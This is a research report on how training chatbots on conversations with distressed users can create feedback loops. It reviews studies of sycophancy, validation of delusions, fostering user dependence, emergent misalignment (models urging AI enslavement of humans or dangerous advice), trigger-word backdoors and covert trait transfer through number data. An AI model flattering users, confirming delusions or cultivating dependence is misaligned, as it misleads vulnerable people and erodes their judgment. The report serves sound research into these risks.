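# Feedback Loops from Training AI Models on Conversations with Distressed Users

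## How conversations with distressed users become training data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write replies one word at a time. Most conversations with them concern ordinary matters, but some are with distressed users, people who are grieving, lonely, suicidal or delusional at the time. The chatbots' developers train later models partly on consumer conversations and on users' ratings. This creates a feedback loop in which conversations with one model help shape the next, whose own conversations can then be used for training. Each cycle of this loop is a retraining round.

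Distressed users may prefer replies that agree with them or keep them company. If training follows that preference, each new model could validate users more, meaning it affirms what they feel, believe or plan. It is often right to validate a feeling, but not a delusion or a dangerous plan. Later models might also encourage more dependence, meaning reliance on the chatbot that displaces other people or the user's own judgment. These changes would depend on a series of technical steps, some of which could equally reduce validation and dependence.

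### From one conversation to the next model

In a hypothetical case, Martin, recently widowed, tells a chatbot that his friends have stopped calling. The chatbot replies that the silence must hurt, that his friends have shown how little they value him, and that it will be there whenever he needs it. Martin presses the thumbs-up button, which approves all three statements together. The first validates a feeling. The second endorses a belief that the model cannot check, and the third invites him back to the chatbot when he might have called a friend.

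A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training adjusts these numbers slightly, over and over, until the model predicts text well. Developers then train the model to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes two stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a prompt with an example reply and adjust the weights to make that reply more probable. OpenAI takes its examples from humans and existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable.

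The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgments so that it can score replies no human has seen. Reinforcement learning against such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Companies have since added other material, such as synthetic examples that they generate from written rules of conduct, but human feedback is still central to the process, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

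Martin's conversation can enter this machinery by several routes, with different effects.

The most direct way a conversation could shape a later model is through imitation. OpenAI lists both the user's prompts and the model's responses among the material it may use to improve its models. The transcript could therefore become a fine-tuning example, with the chatbot's own reply as the text to reproduce. The next model would then be very slightly more likely to answer a lonely message at night with a remark about worthless friends. How often developers reuse deployed replies unedited is not public, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because a thumbs-up would be an easy way to choose which transcripts to use.

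Martin's rating can have a wider effect than his text. A reward model generalises from replies that people have judged to replies they haven't, so his approval, pooled with thousands of others, could raise the score of warm agreement in conversations about a divorce or a quarrel at work, even if nobody copies the sentence about his friends. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in at least one update, to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI weighs such a signal against others for correctness, safety and adherence to its written rules, and the relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

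Developers can also keep only Martin's opening message as a prompt and have a human or another model write a new reply. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' responses. OpenAI has had clinicians write ideal replies to prompts about mental health. A psychologist might answer Martin by asking which friend he misses most. Reinforcement learning uses prompts in a similar way, except that the model being trained writes the new replies. In all these cases, Martin's message determines only which situation the next model practises on, and someone else decides what the model learns to do there.

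Taking a prompt from the middle of a conversation has a drawback, because the prompt then includes the old model's replies as context. Martin's fifth message, for example, makes little sense without the four replies before it. Developers then train the new model to continue from those replies.

Usage figures can also shape the next model, even if the conversation itself is never used for training. Before a wide release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate version and the company compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Suppose a candidate tells Martin what he wants to hear, and he comes back every night that week. His visits slightly strengthen the case for shipping it. The version that ships also writes the replies that the company collects next, so the choice affects the following round even if the training recipe never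 changes. These rounds come quickly, with OpenAI releasing five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch.

A chatbot may become more agreeable towards Martin without any training. Within a conversation, the model receives the exchange so far as input for each new reply, so two hours of lament affect its later replies. Across conversations, a memory feature can store facts about him and supply them when he opens a new chat. Neither changes the model's weights, so a stranger using the same chatbot would notice no difference. Training alters the model's disposition, its tendency to respond in a certain way across many conversations, for every user. Users control memory and training separately, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that turning off one setting does not affect the other.

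Memory and training can still reinforce each other, because a reply skewed by memory may become training data. In its 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases worsened the effects of sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery that conflicts with accuracy or the user's interests. It had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

### What the companies' terms allow

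Whether Martin's conversation can be used for any of this depends on terms he probably accepted without reading. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. That changed on 28 August 2025, when its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans a choice about whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide, and after that date they could not keep using Claude without choosing.

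*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford (2025), examines 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On its reading, all six companies train on chats by default, and Anthropic's new arrangement is an opt-out. Anthropic describes the arrangement as a choice. How far the two descriptions differ in practice depends on how many people click through a pop-up without changing anything, which neither document reports.

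*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September 2026 that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. The details differ between companies. Table entries marked "2025" describe the policies King and colleagues found, mostly from May of that year.

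| Company | Training on consumer chats | How a user can prevent it | How long the company keeps chats | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | A switch in settings, or temporary chats | Indefinitely (2025) | Accounts from 13; sources conflict on the default for linked teen accounts |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | A switch in settings, or incognito chats | Five years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days | No accounts, but no age check at sign-up (2025) |
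| Google | On by default for adults | Turning off "Keep Activity", or temporary chats | 18 months by default; up to three years once a human has reviewed the chat | Trains on ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in (2025) |
| Meta, per King and colleagues | On by default (2025) | No clear route (2025) | Indefinitely (2025) | Accounts from 13, with no separate treatment stated (2025) |

Terms like these set out what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it actually does. Privacy policies often use the word "may", which King and colleagues read as a yes unless the company explicitly rules the practice out. That reading seems safe for OpenAI, at least. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. The terms give much less information about how many conversations a company selects,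 or for which stage of training.

The clause on feedback matters most for Martin because he pressed a rating button. At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down makes the entire conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Similarly, if someone with Keep Activity switched off sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats as context and may use them to improve its models. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists feedback as a ground for use separate from the general training setting. So among people who have opted out, the conversations that become available for training are those in which someone felt strongly enough to rate a reply, which makes them an awkward sample for a feedback loop driven by approval.

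People may regret sharing a conversation once their distress passes, but they can only partly withdraw it from training. Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training. If a user only turns the training setting off, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that their data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. Google keeps chats that a human has reviewed even after the user deletes them, because it has already disconnected them from the account. Long retention also lengthens the feedback loop, since under Anthropic's five-year term a conversation from late 2025 could help train a model in 2030.

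The terms for teenagers are less consistent. Microsoft told users in 2025 that it did not train its Copilot models on people whose accounts showed them to be under 18. OpenAI lets a parent link to a teenager's account and decide whether the teenager's chats may help train models, but its documentation has been inconsistent about the default. One version of OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the setting as off by default, while another lists it as on. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* also reports that it is on by default. Parents who want to be sure can check the setting itself.

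Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, are a larger gap in the evidence. Lonely users probably make up more of their traffic than of ChatGPT's. King and colleagues left out Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, because they excluded companies that had lost most of their staff to a larger firm. Their finding about default training therefore may not apply to companion apps, where the feedback loop might matter most.

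### How much of the data comes from people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most detailed public estimates of how many users are in serious trouble. OpenAI counted both weekly active users and their messages.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
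| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent, including implicit signs (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied these percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time and estimated that about 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million had suicidal plans, and 1.2 million had a possibly unhealthy bond with the chatbot. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

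These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI itself stresses. When a condition is this rare, even a good detector flags many healthy people for each true case, and a small change in the definition can change the estimate a lot. The estimates also cover only severe distress. Someone who is grieving, or lonely in the way Martin is, may not appear in any row of the table, so the total number of distressed users must be higher than the figures suggest, though no one knows by how much. In a newer study from another company, which used a different measure, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 conversations with Claude.

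Even a type of conversation that accounts for only one in 300 conversations can matter in training. A model in supervised fine-tuning learns from words, and some conversations have far more words than others.

Suppose that a severe conversation runs to 30 times the usual length. The 30 is an assumption, chosen for illustration. Out of 300 conversations, 299 ordinary ones then contribute 299 units of text and the severe one contributes 30, which makes 30 out of 329, or about 9%. More generally, if a fraction p of conversations is severe and each is m times as long as the others, their share of the text is

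pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With p at one in 300, a length ratio of 10 gives about 3% and a ratio of 100 gives about 25%. Some troubling conversations are long. In one group that Sharma and colleagues describe, users had Claude script their romantic messages over 50 to more than 100 exchanges per conversation. But that group was not selected for vulnerability, so it is weak evidence about the average severe case.

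Each message share in OpenAI's table is smaller than the matching share of users, but the message shares don't measure how much training data comes from conversations with distressed users. OpenAI counted only the messages that carried a sign of distress, whereas a training example can include everything around such a message. If Martin mentions his loneliness twice in an evening of 60 messages, only two are counted, but the transcript contains all 60.

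If people in severe conversations rated replies five times as often as everyone else (again an invented figure), they would supply about 1.6% of the rated conversations, well above a third of a percent but well below 9%. The outcome of an A/B test depends on what the company measures. Someone who sends 30 times as many messages as the average user counts 30 times as much if the company measures total messages, but the same as anyone else if it measures how many people come back the next day.

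By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education accounts, or on data sent through its API. This leaves out much work traffic, so personal conversations presumably make up a larger share of the training pool than of total use. But people with something painful to write may be the most likely to use temporary chats, which are not used for training, and AI developers filter out some personal detail before training.

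These percentages are not the actual weight of distressed conversations in any company's training, which is not public. A developer could count every conversation equally, whatever its length, which would bring the 9% back to a third of one percent. It could also shorten long transcripts, drop them, or add thousands of specially written examples that outweigh them.

Even an exact overall share would not show which of a model's behaviours these conversations influence. Conversations about spreadsheets teach a model little about how to answer a distressed widower. The relevant examples are the few that resemble his situation, and these could come largely from distressed users even if they are a tiny part of the training data. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 suggests how much targeted work can change a model's replies in such conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing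 example replies and others by rating or analysing the model's replies. OpenAI estimated, using its own guidelines, that replies falling short of its standards for these conversations had become 65% to 80% less frequent. Clinicians who compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller drop in undesired replies, of 39% to 52%. That is still a large change for conversations that make up well under 1% of messages, and training on the wrong examples might make a model's replies worse by a similar amount.

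## What a model learns by imitating supportive conversations

Martin's transcript can shape the next model through imitation even if the developer ignores his thumbs-up. For a conversation x and a reply made up of the words y1, y2, …, yn, supervised fine-tuning lowers the quantity

L = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)],

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after everything before it. Lowering L makes this reply more probable and other replies less so, since the probabilities must add up to one. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reply was kind, true or safe.

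Imitation alone copies a tendency without strengthening it. If the old model endorsed users' gloomy beliefs in 60% of its replies to messages like Martin's, a model that perfectly imitated all those replies would also endorse such beliefs 60% of the time. The rate rises if endorsing replies are overrepresented in the training data. To use invented figures again, if users approved endorsing replies twice as often as other replies and the developer kept only approved transcripts, endorsements would make up 75% of the data. Real models also imitate imperfectly, and in several experiments they have learned more than their examples contained.

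This happens partly because a single example is consistent with many lessons. Martin's transcript could teach a model to be warm to everyone, to be warm only to people who sound lonely, or to agree with lonely people about their friends. The model can easily learn the reply's style, which appears in every sentence, but to learn when to use it, the model needs contrasting examples, such as a chatbot gently questioning a lonely person's belief. Supportive conversations that all went the same way include few such examples.

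Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning without ratings is enough to make a model give in to users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers said they didn't think the answer was right. Base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with assistant training dropped correct answers more often than its base did, including the two that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Every base model already showed a different kind of deference, towards a claim placed in the question itself. However, the study used factual questions, and ratings could still have played an indirect part, because the fine-tuning examples may have come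 from models that developers had trained on ratings.

### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of imitating warm replies more directly. They took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of user-donated ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validating language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from the small Llama-8b up to GPT-4o, and asked them questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

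The researchers reported that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points, so the reported range presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions. Even the average increase is large for models that originally got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The gap between warm and original models also changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or a wrong answer that the user favoured.

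| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one illustration, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees.

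Several controls make explanations other than warmth less likely. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. In the most useful control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing the original models to be warm, without any training, had an effect similar to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

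The study differs from Martin's situation in several ways. Its training conversations were a balanced mix of ordinary requests, and the warmth came from a rewriting step that a retraining round need not include. The tests added one sad sentence to a question with a known answer, whereas nobody can look up whether Martin's friends value him. The researchers do report early signs that warm models also affirm users too much when giving personal advice. They think that using ordinary conversations makes their results conservative, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

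In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is to blame for these declines. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at nearly ten times the size and trained three small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights). As a control that the earlier study lacked, they also trained on the same conversations with their original replies. The original replies lowered performance about as much as the warm ones, or more. In a Llama model, accuracy on common misconceptions fell by 9 points with either set of replies, while the mathematics score fell by 14 points with the original replies and rose by 2 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between the rambling shared chats used for training and the short factual tests.

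Both studies could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and the one small Llama they trained was also the only model that lost general knowledge. Perhaps almost any mismatched fine-tuning harms a small model, while the warm style causes most of the harm in a large one. Testing the unchanged replies on the larger models would help settle the question.

The condition with unchanged replies is more relevant to the feedback loop, because the loop would involve training on something like raw ChatGPT transcripts. On a test of whether models resist agreeing with the user's stated views, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 6.4% to 4.1% in a Qwen model and from 4.3% to 2.1% in a DeepSeek model, but rose from 3.7% to 4.2% in Llama. All three models were so sycophantic to begin with that these changes are weak evidence either way.

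### Learning when to be warm

A sympathetic sentence that is right in one conversation can be dangerous in another. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares how six models responded to delusional users and to users who were distressed but not delusional. In the open models, 73% to 81% of the emotionally validating replies to delusional users also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% in matched conversations with distress alone. Two proprietary models stayed below 5% in both. The study did not retrain any models, but its results suggest that much would depend on which model's transcripts a developer used for training. A new model trained on the open models' replies would learn to combine comfort with agreement when responding to delusional users, where that combination does the most harm.

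Making a model less warm in every conversation is a poor fix for sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which some validation was appropriate. Instructing the models to stick to facts reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven of them significantly more likely to withhold appropriate validation. Without the instruction, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy but failed 26.4% of the scenarios that called for validation, while the other models each failed 5.5% or fewer.

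Training can do somewhat better if the examples vary in tone. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples in which the tone depended on the subject. Replies were direct for mathematics and logic, firm when the user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They compared it with a version in which every reply was warm. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, all three models had higher honesty scores with the varied tone: 42% against 27% for Llama, 51% against 22% for Qwen, and 62% against 55% for DeepSeek. Llama and DeepSeek still scored lower than before training. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, a large relative gain, but it still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time.

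Shi and colleagues also tested questions wrapped in sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks. Honesty under pressure rose by 5 to 24 points in all six model versions, so sadness doesn't push every model towards agreement. The larger effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found may depend on their models or their tests. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six versions. The unmodified Llama model fell from 43% to 29%, sometimes because it pointed the user to crisis services and left the medical question unanswered. That response would be right for some users, but the model used it in the wrong situation.

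### Narrow examples with broad effects

A model trained on replies that validate distressed users might also change how it answers everyone else. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that narrow data can have this kind of effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave sinister answers to unrelated questions, such as telling a bored user to try expired medicines or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

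The controls are the most relevant to validation. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the apparent intent behind a reply as well as its content. If so, training on replies that comfort a widower should have different effects from training on replies that endorse a delusion, even if the wording is similar, because only the latter treat the user badly.

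Training a model on bad advice can misalign it as effectively as training it on bad code. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up work in which fine-tuning on poor medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. A reply praising the plan of someone with mania to empty their savings account would fit into such a dataset.

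However, the effect is uneven. It is stronger when a question has a format similar to the training data, and Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would produce misaligned answers. So harmful validation learned from distressed users might show up mainly with other distressed users, and an average over ordinary questions could miss it.

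None of these experiments used validating replies, and their datasets consisted entirely of bad examples. A company's training mix would contain mostly decent replies, along with material designed to teach good conduct. I therefore expect any spillover from validation to be much milder than these percentages, but the experiments show that a model can learn more than the task it is trained on.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

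A developer who removes every emotional conversation from the data and trains on the old model's other replies may still pass on the old model's traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect. Cloud and colleagues call this transmission of traits subliminal learning.

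Misalignment can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. Researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. The rate was about 8% when the misaligned model instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless.

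The transfer depends on the two models having the same starting point, or a closely matched one. Numbers from one model did not reliably affect a model from a different family, which suggests that the signal is not a hidden meaning that any reader could learn. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose that training has moved the teacher away from the starting model by a small change in weights, d. On any set of prompts, its outputs then differ from the starting model's by roughly Jd, where the matrix J records how outputs respond to weights. A student at the same starting point that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

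d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and unless the overlap is exactly zero, it moves partly in the same direction, whatever the prompts were about. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It guarantees the direction of a tiny step but not its size, so the inherited trait could be too weak to matter.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. In the open models they studied, the transfer was strong only for some sizes of that addition, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also faded when they changed the instructions preceding the conversation. In one case, a trained model named the wolf 50.4% of the time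 under the instructions used in training and 12.9% with none, close to the 8.9% before training.

It is unclear how widely this criticism applies. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, but Ibrahim and colleagues, who also used it, say it trains all the model's weights. If they are right, subliminal learning can still occur with full fine-tuning in at least some models.

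Successive versions of a chatbot may well share a starting model, so the feedback loop could meet the main condition for subliminal learning. But a preference for owls is far simpler than a habit of endorsing frightened people's beliefs, and Cloud and colleagues leave open which complex traits can be transferred this way. For now, subliminal learning is mainly a reason to track which model wrote the training data as well as check the data for visible problems. In an unfiltered loop, the validation would be visible in the data anyway.

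### Supportive conversations worth imitating

The same training can teach better care if the examples are good. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that collections of empathetic conversations differed considerably in their effects on four small models. Training on one widely used collection made three of the models less resistant to harmful requests. Training on a collection of emotional-support conversations made two less resistant and the other two more resistant.

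Cheung and Yang then rewrote ordinary conversations so that the users sounded sceptical and blunt while the assistant stayed warm and calming. After training on these, all four models resisted harmful requests better and wrote more warmly. Rewriting only the users' side gave much of the safety benefit but no gain in warmth. The full method also beat plain warm rewriting in all four models when applied to 1,000 mental-health conversations. The method probably works because its replies combine warmth and firmness, so the model doesn't learn to treat kindness as a form of compliance. But Cheung and Yang tested refusals of harmful requests, not whether a model declines to agree with a sad person's account of their friends, which is harder to recognise.

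Shi and colleagues also raised warmth with little loss of factual accuracy. When they trained Llama on warm replies to tasks that resembled the tests, its score for answering counselling questions rose from 3.47 to 3.61, while its scores for trivia, medical knowledge and common misconceptions stayed the same. However, its honesty under pressure dropped from 50% to 27%, which a developer who tested only factual accuracy would have missed.

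GPT-4o wrote the replies in both of these studies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using responses from skilled therapists, who can disagree with someone warmly, but they leave open whether this would work. The closest public result is from OpenAI's October 2025 update. The improvement OpenAI reported reflects everything the clinicians contributed, including ratings and analysis, so it can't be attributed to their example replies alone.

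Therapists' own writing may not be the best example for a chatbot to imitate either. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated ChatGPT's answers above those of other therapists on all six dimensions, although only 23 therapist responses were available. Having clinicians correct a chatbot's replies might work better than having them write new ones. In Martin's case, a clinician would only need to keep the sentence about how much the silence must hurt and replace the judgment of his friends with a question about them.

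## Which replies people rate highly when they are upset

Martin gave a thumbs-up to a reply that disparaged his friends. If he would have liked the clinician's version just as much, training on ratings like his would do little harm, because ratings make later models worse only if people rate replies that are worse for them more highly. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from a study of real conversations with Claude and a set of experiments on advice about personal conflicts.

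### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues studied how often chatbots disempower their users. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. The researchers could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could have these effects.

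The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The rates below are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

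| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the chatbot | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

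About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those on software. Potential also rose with the user's vulnerability.

When a chatbot risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing things. These cases were most often about what other people think or feel. The remark about Martin's friends fits this pattern.

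Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

To look further back, the researchers used conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential grew over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

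A feedback loop that rewarded validation could produce such a rise, but so could several other things. The timing roughly matches the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the increase built up over months rather than jumping at release. Personal topics became more common among rated conversations, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer plain mistakes, people may have had fewer failures to complain about, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those they rated. Sharma and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. Anthropic adds that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a simple feedback loop.

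### How users rated these conversations

Across all rated conversations, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up, and Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern whatever the topic. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would therefore reward some of the behaviour that worried the researchers.

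Approval fell well below the baseline when a conversation contained signs that the user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. This drop partly reflects how distortion was measured, because the signs often included expressions of regret, and a user who regrets, say, a message to an ex-partner knows that something went wrong. But ratings stayed above the baseline when users had apparently adopted a false belief. A user who thinks Claude has helped them uncover a plot has no reason to complain.

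The above-baseline ratings may come mostly from moderate cases. In the December sample, moderate cases outnumbered severe ones by about five to one for reality distortion and by more than fifty to one for action distortion. If the rated conversations had a similar mix, the combined result is weak evidence of how people rate a chatbot that confirms a delusion.

Some of the difference could also come from timing. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while flagged conversations were becoming more common. A disproportionate share of flagged conversations therefore came from months when users gave higher ratings in general. Even if users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month, this could put them up to four points above the overall baseline. The researchers report checking the pattern within topics but not within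 months, so only a gap of more than four points would clearly need another explanation.

A more basic problem is that each user saw only one version of the conversation. Someone who tells Claude a theory about their neighbours may press thumbs-up because Claude was patient, and might have done the same if Claude had patiently disagreed.

### What a reward model does with such replies

Companies can train on signals other than raw thumbs ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with a message inviting a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 most likely to elicit such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

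The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring reply from a group, and varied the size of the group. A larger group selects more strongly for whatever the reward model favours. The share of disempowering replies among the winners should therefore have grown with group size if the reward model favoured them, and shrunk if it penalised them, but it changed little. The reward model did not show the clear preference for disempowering replies that raw user ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably select against them either.

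The test used artificial prompts, and the model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. The labels are also debatable. In one example, a user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the chatbot to decide what they should do. Both replies tell them to eat and then return to the report. The reply that only gave instructions was labelled disempowering and scored 0.838, while the one that ended by asking what felt doable scored −0.139. For someone too overwhelmed to think, the instructions may well be the better reply.

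### Experiments with sycophantic advice

An experiment can show how people would have rated a different reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or disagreed with that person. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up either to back them or to disagree with them.

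| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

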